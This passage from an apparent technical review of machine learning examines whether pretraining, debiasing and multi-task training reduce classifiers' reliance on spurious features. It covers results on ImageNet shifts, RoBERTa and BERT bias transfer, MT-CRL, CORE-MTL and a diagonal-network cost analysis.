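They made four shifts from ImageNet. For an in-support shift with a spurious feature, they gave half the training images a colour tint specific to their class and the other half a random tint, then tinted all the test images at random. The other in-support shift reversed which classes were common. For the two out-of-support shifts, they changed only the test images, tinting them in one and turning them upside down in the other.

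Two pretrained networks, one of them CLIP, had substantial effective robustness to the new tints and the upside-down images, but almost none to the class-specific tints or the changed class frequencies. Training the head first made no difference to the results on these last two shifts, which are in-support. Starting CLIP from a zero-shot head, which is built from the class names and needs no target data, made no difference either. A good starting head therefore did not protect the network from a shortcut in the target data.

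Very low learning rates and short training preserved some robustness to the class-specific tints, because the network stayed close to its starting point. But they generally lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted images.

Pretraining did help somewhat when 90% of the training images had the class-specific tint. Images with a random tint were then so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and the pretrained networks may have generalised better from the few they saw. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for earlier evidence that pretrained language models can cope with some spurious correlations. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which the source weights can matter again if the target data contain no counterexamples to a shortcut, because inputs on which the shortcut fails can then lie outside the span of those data.

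Natural shifts usually mix both kinds. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from sketches and other renditions of the same classes. They counted an image as in-support if the classifier scored it as similar enough to an ImageNet photograph. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness was much higher on the out-of-support images. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so the in-support result for sketches depends on very few images.

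Pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy even when effective robustness is zero, because a pretrained model can be more accurate on both the original and the shifted data and still lie exactly on the line. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that better pretraining raised worst-group accuracy, even though pretraining gave almost no effective robustness to dataset bias here.

If pretraining and debiasing address different failures, using both should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where the test images come from later years and accuracy varies between world regions. Pretraining improved effective robustness for the worst region, as did refitting the head on region-balanced data, and combining the two improved it most. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images.

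### A small dataset without the shortcut

The experiment with 64 edited portraits, described in the previous section, removes the bias from the target data instead of protecting the source features from it. The image editor tended to change eye colour and skin tone as well as hair colour, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only its changes to the hair.

The network fine-tuned on these portraits was more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Both started from CLIP's extractor and a zero-shot head for "blond" and "non-blond", so the difference in robustness came from the target data. Measured by worst-group accuracy, fine-tuning on CelebA produced little more effective robustness than training from scratch on the same data.

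Good source features still made the small dataset practical. Networks trained from scratch on edited portraits also became robust but were much less accurate, even with many more images. Editing helped but was not essential, since a classifier that started from CLIP was also accurate and robust after training on 64 unedited portraits of women, balanced between blond and non-blond.

Developing the method took more data than the figure of 64 suggests, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 such datasets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Even so, the result agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that modest changes to the target data can greatly reduce bias.

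### Debiased language models

Research on language models is more mixed on whether bias reduction during source training lasts. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on a source task with a bias-reduction method. They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole network on a target task without further bias reduction.

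For hate speech, their method penalised reliance on terms for social groups, such as "Muslim":

minimise ℓ + α Σ φ(w, x)².

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction caused by deleting the word w from the text x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For gender and dialect, they also trained the extractor against a second network whose task was to predict the sensitive attribute from the features.

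The measures of bias differed between tasks. The template score for hate speech uses 77,000 generated sentences and adds up how far each group term's false-positive rate is from the overall rate. News accuracy is the share of sentences the model labels as harmless, out of 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention a group. Dialect accuracy is the same measure for tweets in African American English, all of which the researchers treated as harmless. For coreference, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to, the stereotype gap is the difference in F1, a measure of accuracy, between sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs and sentences that contradict them.

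| Target task and measure | Target only | Ordinary source, fine-tuned | Debiased source, fine-tuned | Debiased source, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, template score (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Hate speech on Gab, news accuracy | 72.1 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 84.5 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, template score (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, news accuracy | 73.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 | 64.6 |
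| Toxic tweets, dialect accuracy | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Coreference, stereotype gap (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

With full fine-tuning, the debiased source model did better than the ordinary one on every measure in the table. But most of the improvement in the template scores came from ordinary source training. On Gab, a social network, ordinary source training lowered the score by 6.0 points and debiasing lowered it by another 1.8, a difference within the variation between runs. On tweets, however, nearly all the gain came from debiasing. On coreference, transfer increased the bias, and debiasing the source removed only part of the increase.

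The benefits of debiasing carried over better when the source and target data were similar. When Jin and colleagues split the Gab dataset in half and used one half as the source, the template score fell from 21.5 without transfer to 17.7 with an ordinary source model and 10.0 with a debiased one. Applying the penalty during target training still worked better than transferring a debiased model, with template scores of 4.2 on Gab and 3.8 on Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum.

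Freezing the debiased extractor reduced bias on Gab but increased it on Stormfront and the tweets. It also made the models worse at all three tasks. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen extractor is too inflexible to learn the new task properly, so the classifier relies on simple correlations. Bao and colleagues' frozen text classifiers failed in a similar way.

The protection may survive full fine-tuning partly because the penalty also makes φ less sensitive to changes in the network's weights. Early updates on the target data would then have little effect on the importance of group terms. In the hate-speech models that Jin and colleagues examined, both the importance and its sensitivity stayed low throughout target training.

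Debiasing one source model against several biases at once was less reliable. When it was debiased on hate speech, toxic tweets and biographies together, five of six runs produced unusable coreference models.

### When the target data outweigh the source

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found much less benefit from changing the source model. They also used RoBERTa, with two target tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using more than 400,000 biographies. The other was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

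For occupations, they measured the source model's bias by how strongly it associated "she" or "he" with each job in sentences such as "she is a nurse". They measured the target model's bias by the ratio

P(correct | occupation, she/her) / P(correct | occupation, he/him).

For toxicity, the source measure was how negatively the model completed sentences about a social group, and the target measure was based on false positives for comments mentioning that group.

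They then altered the source model by subtracting the directions associated with bias from its word embeddings (the vectors that represent words), adding random noise to the embeddings, or skipping pretraining. Subtracting the bias directions changed the source measure as intended but left the occupation classifier's bias almost unchanged. Surgeons with he/him biographies were still 1.3 times as likely to receive the correct label as those with she/her biographies. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias in toxicity classification, but not the largest biases.

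To compare the influence of the two stages, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression for each task. For occupations it was

log(target ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · source bias + β₂ · share of she/her biographies + template and model effects.

| Task | Change in source model or target data | Associated change in target model |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Source association between pronoun and job falls by 0.3 | Ratio rises by 0.5% |
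| Occupations | Share of she/her biographies rises by 10% | Ratio rises by 6.5% |
| Toxicity | Negative sentiment in source model rises by 0.1 | False-positive rate rises by 3.7% |
| Toxicity | Share of toxic mentions rises by 10% | False-positive rate rises by 6.3% |

The target data had the larger association in both tasks, though a 0.1 change in sentiment is not equivalent to a 10% change in toxic mentions. The figures are also associations across models and groups, so changing the target data by 10% might not have the stated effect.

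Balancing the number of she/her and he/him biographies within each occupation in the target data left the biases almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the results before and after. Even when their numbers are equal, biographies of women and men may still differ in wording, and some may be harder to classify.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with BERT, an older language model, and tested this explanation. They also found that the target data mattered more than the source model's bias and that balancing did not help. But when they deleted the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" or "she", the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation. Words closely associated with gender evidently still influenced the classifier after the pronouns were removed.

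Pretraining mattered more when the target data contained no evidence about a group. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned the identity terms they were testing, a network without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.09 between the results before and after. In the pretrained network the correlation was 0.93, and it still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. This resembles the yellow-square experiments, where a source association survived because the target data contained no evidence against it. A few mentions in the target data were enough for the network without pretraining to develop the same biases as the pretrained one.

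### Do these studies disagree?

The studies changed the source model in different ways. Jin and colleagues trained it on a labelled task and penalised the same behaviour they later measured, often on a very similar target task. Steed and colleagues mostly altered word embeddings or removed pretraining. Neither change necessarily teaches a network to ignore group terms when it classifies text. Steed and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with Jin and colleagues' because both show that fine-tuning can overwrite biases from pretraining.

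Their effect sizes are not comparable either, because a sum of false-positive differences, a ratio of true-positive rates and a regression coefficient are on different scales. Readers also can't infer worst-group accuracy from these measures. A classifier that correctly identifies 60% of surgeons in both pronoun groups has a perfect ratio of 1, while one that correctly identifies 80% of the women and 90% of the men has a worse ratio but a much higher worst-group accuracy. News accuracy and dialect accuracy have another weakness, because a classifier that never flags anything would score 100% on both.

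A gap between groups also does not establish that a model relies on a particular shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for such reliance more directly. A language model writes short programs that can check any text for surface patterns, such as the presence of "never". The method discards patterns that do not reliably predict a label, then edits texts to remove a remaining pattern while preserving the meaning. If the probability of the associated label then drops, the classifier was relying on that pattern.

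Among classifiers trained on MultiNLI, this procedure confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. Patterns associated with contradiction that influenced BERT did not affect RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same biased target data, so their different pretraining probably affected which shortcuts they adopted. This qualifies the rule that pretraining does not help with dataset bias, although the two models also differ in other ways.

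Ravuru and Srivastava next refitted the heads on data balanced by the confirmed patterns. Overall accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading sign that one sentence follows from the other. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1%, the same as with human-labelled groups. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no pattern that the classifier relied on, and balancing the data by the unconfirmed patterns did not help.

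Source biases may matter more when developers adapt a model by prompting, because there is no training on target data that could overwrite them. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* examines prompt-adapted models, including Mistral, and contrasts its findings with those of the fine-tuning studies.

In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use demographic information as a shortcut. They asked the models to predict whether a person of a given age, gender, education or living area would believe a claim. They chose claims that the groups had believed at matching rates, so demographic information could not improve the predictions. They then swapped the demographic description, for example from rural to urban, and counted how often the answer changed. Across this and two related tests, Mistral's answers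 changed least, while those of the Llama and DeepSeek models changed considerably more.

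## Does joint multi-task training lower or raise reliance on spurious features?

Joint multi-task training can raise or lower reliance on spurious features. It tends to raise reliance on a spurious feature when the other task needs that feature and the feature also predicts the target label in the training data. It can lower reliance when the other task needs the target task's core features, especially if the shared extractor has little capacity for other features. Many of the measured effects are only a few points, and the largest comes from a simulation.

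Researchers often call the source task in joint training the auxiliary task, because its only purpose is to improve performance on the target task. Some of the studies below instead treat all tasks as equally important.

### How one task's core feature becomes another's shortcut

Joint training may raise reliance on spurious features because the shared extractor has to encode what every task needs, including features that are spurious for some of them. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that learns both to recognise cows and to classify scenes. The scene task needs the background, so the extractor has to encode pastures. If most cows in the training data stand in pastures, the cow classifier can use that background feature as a shortcut.

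In this example, the correlation is between the labels of the two tasks. Both tasks use the same images, so the source and target data both contain the bias.

To see how strong the incentive is, suppose the labels Y_a and Y_b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in a fraction m of the training data. The feature F_a depends only on Y_a, and F_b only on Y_b. Let r be the log odds that Y_b is +1 given F_b. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that Y_a is +1 given both features are

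(log odds from F_a alone) + ln [(m·eʳ + 1 − m) / ((1 − m)·eʳ + m)].

If F_b makes it almost certain that Y_b is +1, r is very large and the second term approaches ln[m/(1 − m)]. When the labels agree 90% of the time, this is ln 9, or 2.20, so knowing the other label multiplies the odds by nine. If F_b predicts Y_b correctly only 80% of the time, the term is 1.05 at the same rate of agreement. When the labels agree 50% of the time, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the term is zero for every value of F_b.

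The effect on accuracy depends on how well the task's own core feature predicts its label. The next table assumes that F_b predicts Y_b perfectly and that the head learned from data with 90% agreement.

| Accuracy of own core feature | Log odds from own feature | Feature that decides conflicts | Accuracy at 90% agreement | Accuracy at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | Other task's | 90% | 50% |
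| 95% | 2.94 | Own | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, the head is wrong on every example where the labels disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Training this head on data with 50% agreement would remove the weight on F_b, as balanced data did in the earlier worked example. In the second row, the head also gives F_b some weight, but too little to change any prediction, so a non-zero weight on another task's feature does not always lower accuracy.

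Hu and colleagues prove that the best classifier for one task uses the other task's feature whenever m differs from 0.5. They also show that with limited training data, a classifier can give that feature some weight even at m = 0.5 by fitting chance correlations. Adding tasks adds more features that can correlate with a label by chance.

But this proof does not establish that joint training is worse than training on one task. The best classifier for Y_a is the same whether or not the network also learns to predict Y_b, and a single-task network sees the same images with the same correlation. The argument also needs the claim that joint training makes F_b easier to use because the other head requires the extractor to encode it. That claim is plausible but needs experimental support. The argument also does not account for the penalty that joint training places on features, which can favour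 some features over others.

### Tests with correlated labels

Hu and colleagues built two datasets in which they knew which features caused each label. The first has numerical features generated from two binary labels that agree at different rates in training and testing. The second places two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. Certain digit pairs occur in training, and none of them occurs in the test data.

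They measured reliance on spurious features using gradients. For each feature, they calculated how much a small change in it would alter the score for the correct label. They then found the share of the total that came from features with no causal relation to that label.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Share of gradient on non-causal features |
|---|---|---|---|
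| Numerical features, single-task | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.128 |
| Numerical features, joint | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.246 |
| Digit pairs, single-task | 0.981 | 0.874 | 0.261 |
| Digit pairs, joint | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.328 |

Joint training lowered validation accuracy by 2.4 and 2.8 points, without lowering training accuracy, and raised the share of gradient on non-causal features. The single-task networks also relied on non-causal features to some extent, as expected when those features predict the label. All the accuracies are averages, so in the first dataset, accuracy could have fallen further on examples with unfamiliar label combinations.

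The gap between joint and single-task training widened as the number of tasks rose from two to eight. Accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.719 with joint training and from 0.874 to 0.797 with single-task training. The non-causal share of the gradient rose from 0.328 to 0.594 with joint training and from 0.261 to 0.435 with single-task training. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because most features in an eight-task dataset belong to other tasks, so the larger rise under joint training is better evidence of harm than the rise alone.

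Hu and colleagues studied a less artificial example, film ratings. They treated each genre as a separate task and used the words in film titles as one of the inputs. In the joint model, one part of the network improved predictions of children's film ratings on the training data but made them worse on later data. The words that most activated it included "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest this is because some children's titles contain "club", which often appears with those words in crime and war titles.

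*ORCA* (2025) describes a related problem in models that jointly predict whether a user will click on an item and how long the user will then spend on it. Conventional models of this kind predict too many very short and very long times. *ORCA* attributes this to a spurious influence of the click task and gives more weight to examples with accurate click predictions but inaccurate time predictions. It chooses these examples using a hypothesis about where the influence is strongest, so its results are weaker evidence than the tests with known causes.

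### Separate modules and separate streams

To reduce this sharing of shortcuts, Hu and colleagues replaced the single extractor with several modules and gave each task a learned weight for each module. Their method, MT-CRL, penalises correlations between the outputs of different modules, so that each module encodes different information. A second penalty encourages each task to use only a few modules, and a balancing term keeps all the modules in use.

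The last component compares environments. If a module helps a task on the training data but not on the validation data, the gradient for that module's weight will differ between the two. MT-CRL penalises this variation:

Σ over tasks t and environments e of (1/E) · ‖gₜₑ − ḡₜ‖²,

where gₜₑ is the gradient of task t's loss with respect to its module weights in environment e, ḡₜ is the average over environments, and E is the number of environments. In the experiments, the training and validation sets served as the two environments. For fairness, the other methods also received the validation data, as extra training examples.

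The next table gives the relative percentage improvement over plain joint training. Taskonomy and NYUv2 contain indoor scenes, and Cityscapes contains street scenes. Their tasks include estimating depth and labelling the object at each pixel. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of two tasks' gradients before each update.

| Method | Digit pairs | Film ratings | Taskonomy | Cityscapes | NYUv2 | Average |
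|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | +3.3 | +0.2 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −12.2 | −2.7 |
| Joint with PCGrad | +4.5 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +7.4 | +3.5 |
| MT-CRL without the environment penalty | +5.9 | +0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| MT-CRL | +8.1 | +1.1 | +7.1 | +2.8 | +8.2 | +5.5 |

MT-CRL's average gain of 5.5% is well above PCGrad's, and the environment penalty accounts for nearly half of that gain. But the single-task results weaken the case that joint training is generally harmful. Plain joint training did better than single-task training on all three sets of natural scenes, even though the test images came from different buildings, cities or types of scene than the training images. It did clearly worse only on the digit pairs, where the researchers deliberately changed how the labels were correlated.

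PCGrad's gain on the digit pairs also complicates the explanation. PCGrad changes how the tasks' gradients combine and has no step for detecting spurious features, yet it more than recovered the loss from joint training. *Exploring Transferability of Self-Supervised Learning by Task Conflict Calibration* (2025) offers a possible link. It restates the result about correlated labels for networks trained without human labels, and treats opposing gradients as a sign of interference from other tasks' features.

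Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, argue that balancing gradients cannot solve the problem if the extractor mixes core features with nuisance features such as lighting and background. In their model, the extractor rotates the two kinds of feature into each other by an angle ψ. They prove that for some task and some change in the nuisance features, the increase in loss from training to test data is at least

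c · sin²ψ · ‖Σ_test − Σ_train‖,

where c is a positive constant and the Σs are the covariances of the nuisance features. The theorem does not mean that every head must fail. A rotation is reversible, so a linear head that receives all the rotated features could in principle separate them again.

*CORE-MTL* splits the extractor's output into two streams and feeds only one to the task heads. A decoder rebuilds the image from both streams, which encourages the second stream to hold the information the tasks do not need. During training, the method also swaps in the second stream from other images and requires the predictions to stay correct.

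Wu and colleagues trained *CORE-MTL* and ten other joint-training methods on images from the video game GTA5, then tested them on images of real streets. *CORE-MTL* scored 54.4% on the main measure, the overlap between predicted and true object regions, compared with 54.1% for plain joint training with equal task weights. Eight of the nine more elaborate baselines scored lower than plain joint training. The advantage of *CORE-MTL* was clearer for depth, where it had 27% lower absolute error than plain joint training.

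A more direct test of shortcuts gave each class of object in the street scenes a fixed colour during training, then swapped the colours between classes at test time. *CORE-MTL* again did best. These comparisons support separating the streams, but the one on real streets did not include a single-task model, so it cannot show whether plain joint training raised or lowered reliance on nuisance features.

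### Reconstructing the input

Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues argue in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* that joint training can help. Their auxiliary task is to reconstruct the input from a corrupted version. The inputs come from the target dataset, so the bias is in the target data and there is no separate source dataset.

Their argument concerns the variance of each feature. Suppose x is one feature of the input and the network receives x̃ = x + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ_n². The simplest reconstruction multiplies x̃ by a weight w. The best weight minimises

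½ E[(x − w·x̃)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = E[x·x̃] / E[x̃²]. Because the noise is independent of x, the numerator is E[x²] and the denominator is E[x²] + σ_n². If the feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance σ² within each class, then E[x²] = σ² + 1, so

w = (σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + σ_n²).

The weight rises with σ², so reconstruction favours features that vary more. Classification can instead favour features that vary less. A spurious feature with low variance within each of its two values gives a clear signal, so a classifier will tend to rely on it if the feature predicts the label.

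In the simulation, the core feature has variance 0.6 and the spurious feature 0.1. The spurious attribute matches the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples, again 90%. With noise of variance 1, the reconstruction weights are 1.6/2.6 = 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 = 0.52 for the spurious one.

This preference matters most when the shared layer cannot represent both features at full strength. Under the same assumptions, using the core feature reduces the squared reconstruction error by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.58 for the spurious feature, so a network with limited capacity achieves lower error by favoring the core feature. If the network has enough capacity to reconstruct both, its classification head can still rely on the spurious one.

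Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by limiting the capacity of the shared layer, fixing the sum of its absolute weights at either 0.1 or 10. With the limit at 0.1, adding reconstruction as an auxiliary task raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 94.0%. With the looser limit of 10, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 48.3% to 0%.

The derivation also shows that reconstruction should fail when the spurious feature has the higher variance, because it then favours that feature. This could easily happen with photographs, where the background often fills most of the image. The spurious feature was also the larger one in the simulation by Holstege and colleagues described earlier.

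### Results on birds and comments

For real data, the auxiliary task was to fill in hidden image patches or hidden words. Kulkarni and colleagues could not limit individual core and spurious weights in these networks, so they penalised the absolute size of the last shared layer's outputs:

L_target + α·L_aux + β·(‖h_target‖₁ + ‖h_aux‖₁).

Here h_target and h_aux are the shared features for the two tasks, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and α and β set the strength of the auxiliary task and the penalty. The comment data are a 5% sample of CivilComments. The researchers selected models either by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, or by worst-group validation accuracy.

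| Training | Birds, selected by average | Birds, selected by worst group | Comments, selected by average | Comments, selected by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 80.1 | 85.4 | 51.6 | 67.4 |
| Target only, with penalty | 82.0 | 86.4 | 51.6 | 66.3 |
| Plain joint | 80.1 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| Joint, with penalty | 83.3 | 87.5 | 53.7 | 69.4 |

Plain joint training left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 80.1% on Waterbirds and raised it from 51.6% to 58.3% on the comment data. Adding the penalty gave the best result in three of the four columns, but in the comment data without group labels it removed most of the gain from plain joint training. When models were selected by average accuracy, the standard deviations over five runs ranged from 3.4 to 6.6 points, so most differences in those columns are within the variation between runs.

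The penalty alone accounts for more than half of the gain on birds when group labels are unavailable. The best penalty strength seems to depend on the dataset, since stronger penalties tended to go with higher worst-group accuracy on birds but lower accuracy on comments. Using group labels to choose models made a bigger difference than joint training, at 5.3 points for the target-only bird models and 15.8 for the comment models.

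On the full comment dataset, regularised joint training reached 68.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 61.3% for target-only training. On MultiNLI, joint training scored 69.7% and target-only training 67.6%. Both target-only results came from an earlier study, so differences in training could explain part of the gains. Group DRO scored 69.9% on the comment dataset and 78.0% on MultiNLI.

The choice of auxiliary task mattered too. On Waterbirds, learning to match two altered versions of the same image worked about as well as filling in hidden patches. On comments, predicting the next word gave no improvement over target-only training. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction suits BERT poorly because BERT learned to use the words on both sides of a gap. Without pretraining, regularised joint training scored 1.7% on Waterbirds, against 4.5% for target-only training, which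 is consistent with the earlier point that this approach needs pretraining.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

Joint training may also help by letting the network learn more from the few target examples that contradict a shortcut, without making it prefer core features in general. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this on two language tasks in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*.

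In the first, the target dataset was MultiNLI and the difficult test set was HANS, where word overlap is misleading. In the second, the network had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Pairs with the same words usually do, so the difficult test set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. The auxiliary datasets covered both kinds of task and included some difficult examples.

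| Model and test set | Target only | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa, HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT, PAWS from Quora | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa, PAWS from Quora | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| BERT, PAWS from Wikipedia | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa, PAWS from Wikipedia | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Five of the six differences were significant, and the exception was RoBERTa on HANS. On ordinary test data, joint training lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about one point and slightly raised it on Quora.

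To find the source of the gain, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the training data. Only 247 of the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs have exactly the same words but different meanings. Removing 228 of these reduced jointly trained BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% it reached with target-only training. Removing 228 random Quora pairs instead reduced it only to 44.3%.

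The counterexamples in the auxiliary data mattered much less. Removing 727 of them from MultiNLI lowered PAWS accuracy to 44.3%, compared with 45.0% after removing random examples. Leaving out HANS lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, while leaving out all of MultiNLI lowered it by 3.6. So MultiNLI was useful even though it has a similar word-overlap bias, probably because both tasks require the network to compare the meanings of two sentences, which it must also do to learn from the rare Quora counterexamples.

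The gains on HANS fit this explanation. With joint training, BERT's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on pairs whose words overlap in any order, but by less than three points on each of the other two kinds of pair. About 85% of the relevant counterexamples in MultiNLI are of the first kind. Joint training helped the network generalise from the exceptions it had seen, but hardly helped it with kinds of exception that were rare in the target data.

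### When the auxiliary task is to predict the spurious feature

The effect of joint training depends on how the features the auxiliary task needs are related to the target label. Learning them can help if they are core features of the target task, but it makes a shortcut easier to use if they only correlate with the label in the training data. The strongest test is to keep the auxiliary task the same and change only that correlation.

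Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, used multi-task training to vary how strongly chest X-ray models encoded age. The target task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and a second head predicted the patient's age. They multiplied the age head's gradient by a factor before it reached the shared extractor. A positive factor made the extractor encode age more strongly, and a negative factor removed information about age. They trained 125 models on each version of the data, with five runs for each of 25 factors.

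In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. Brown and colleagues made a biased version in which the gap was 11.2 years and a balanced version with no age difference. They measured unfairness by how much the true and false positive rates changed with age. They measured age encoding by the error of a new head trained to predict age, so a negative correlation between this error and unfairness means models with more information about age were less fair.

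| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Biased | −0.668 |
| Original | −0.224 |
| Balanced | 0.116 (not significant) |

How strongly the models encoded age affected their fairness only when age predicted the diagnosis. Among models that predicted age with similar errors (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance changed by an average of 47% per decade of age in the biased data and 1.6% in the balanced data. In the biased data, making the extractor encode less about age roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced overall performance.

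A study of skin images is consistent with the balanced result. In *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, with or without a second head that predicted the patient's sex. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% but kept malignant and benign lesions equally common within each sex, so sex did not predict the diagnosis. The second head had no significant effect on the performance gap between women and men.

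Training the extractor to hide the patient's sex reduced the gap only when all the training patients were women. Removing information about sex is unlikely to explain this reduction, because the second head could not learn to distinguish women from men when every patient had the same sex label.

It also matters whether the network predicts the extra information or receives it as an input. *In-N-Out* (2020) found that supplying auxiliary information as an input could lower accuracy on unfamiliar real-world data, whereas pretraining a network to predict the same information raised it. That experiment trained the two tasks in sequence, so it supports using a suitable auxiliary task but doesn't show that joint training helps.

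A correlation between the two labels makes a shortcut possible, but a network may not use it. Brown and colleagues also examined a model that identified skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and was much less likely to detect acne in older patients. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on this unfairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07), so the cause was probably something other than an age shortcut.

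## Which source features does each method favour, and why?

All three methods favour features that the source task relied on, but to different degrees. In a simple network that Lippl and Lindsey analyse, frozen transfer penalises the use of a feature the source task barely used about 100 times as much as the use of one it relied on. The ratio is about 9 for fine-tuning and 2.4 for joint training.

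Freezing should therefore make the core feature hardest to adopt if the source task relied on a spurious feature and neglected the core one, but should protect the core feature best if the source task relied on it. These are inferences from the theory, because Lippl and Lindsey did not test spurious features.

### A network with one path per feature

The model is a diagonal linear network. Each input feature x has its own first-layer weight w and head weight v, and the network's score is the sum of v·w·x over all features. The product v·w is the feature's coefficient. Below, a denotes a feature's coefficient after source training, and b denotes its coefficient in the target classifier.

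Among the sets of coefficients that fit the target data perfectly, training ends at the one with the lowest total penalty, where each feature's penalty depends on a and b. The penalty describes the combined effect of the starting weights and gradient descent, and is not a term in the loss.

Source training from tiny initial weights leaves each feature with a first-layer weight of size √|a|. In frozen transfer, a target coefficient of b then requires a head weight of b/√|a|. Gradient descent from zero finds the head with the smallest sum of squared weights, so the cost is

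b² / |a|.

This is the preference for large-scale features described earlier, with the source task setting the scale.

Fine-tuning can change both weights. If the new head starts at zero, the cost is

|a| · q(2b/|a|), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

In joint training, both tasks share w, so a = w·v₁ and b = w·v₂. The sum of squared weights is w² + (a² + b²)/w², which has a minimum of 2√(a² + b²). The source task alone would cost 2|a|, so the extra cost of using the feature for the target task is

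2√(a² + b²) − 2|a|.

The fine-tuning cost is exact for this network when the steps are very small. For joint training, Lippl and Lindsey assume, as an approximation, that training finds the smallest weights that fit both tasks.

The table gives the cost of a target coefficient of 1.

| Source coefficient a | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Joint, extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 4.19 | 1.81 |
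| 0.01 | 100 | 8.62 | 1.98 |

The methods differ greatly on features with small source coefficients and barely on those with large ones. With a frozen extractor, b grows only through the head, at a speed proportional to |a|. In fine-tuning, growth in either weight speeds up growth in the other, so a feature with a small source coefficient starts slowly and then accelerates. In joint training, the extra penalty never exceeds 2|b|, the penalty for learning the feature for the target task alone.

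### What the costs imply for spurious features

Suppose the source task gave a spurious feature a coefficient of 1 and the core feature a coefficient of 0.01. Both features match the label in every target training example, but the core feature is three times as large. A classifier fits these data if 3b_core + b_spurious = 1. The next table shows the solution each method favours. For joint training, it assumes that the source data determine the source coefficients. The last column gives the score for the correct label when the spurious feature reverses, so a negative score is an error.

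| Method | Share of score from core feature | Share from spurious feature | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 8% | 92% | −0.83 |
| Fine-tuned | 15% | 85% | −0.70 |
| Joint | 65% | 35% | 0.29 |

Only the jointly trained classifier is still correct after the reversal. But if the source task relied on the core feature instead, and the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, the two features' shares swap. The frozen and fine-tuned classifiers are then correct after the reversal, and the joint one is wrong.

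The second case resembles Bao and colleagues' bird experiments, where frozen transfer did much better than fine-tuning after protected source training. But joint training did about as well as freezing in those experiments, which this calculation does not predict.

The differences between the methods also disappear if the two features are equally large in every target example. All three then divide the score in proportion to the source coefficients, with 99% going to the feature the source task relied on. Switching methods would not help, because the target data provide no reason to prefer the other feature.

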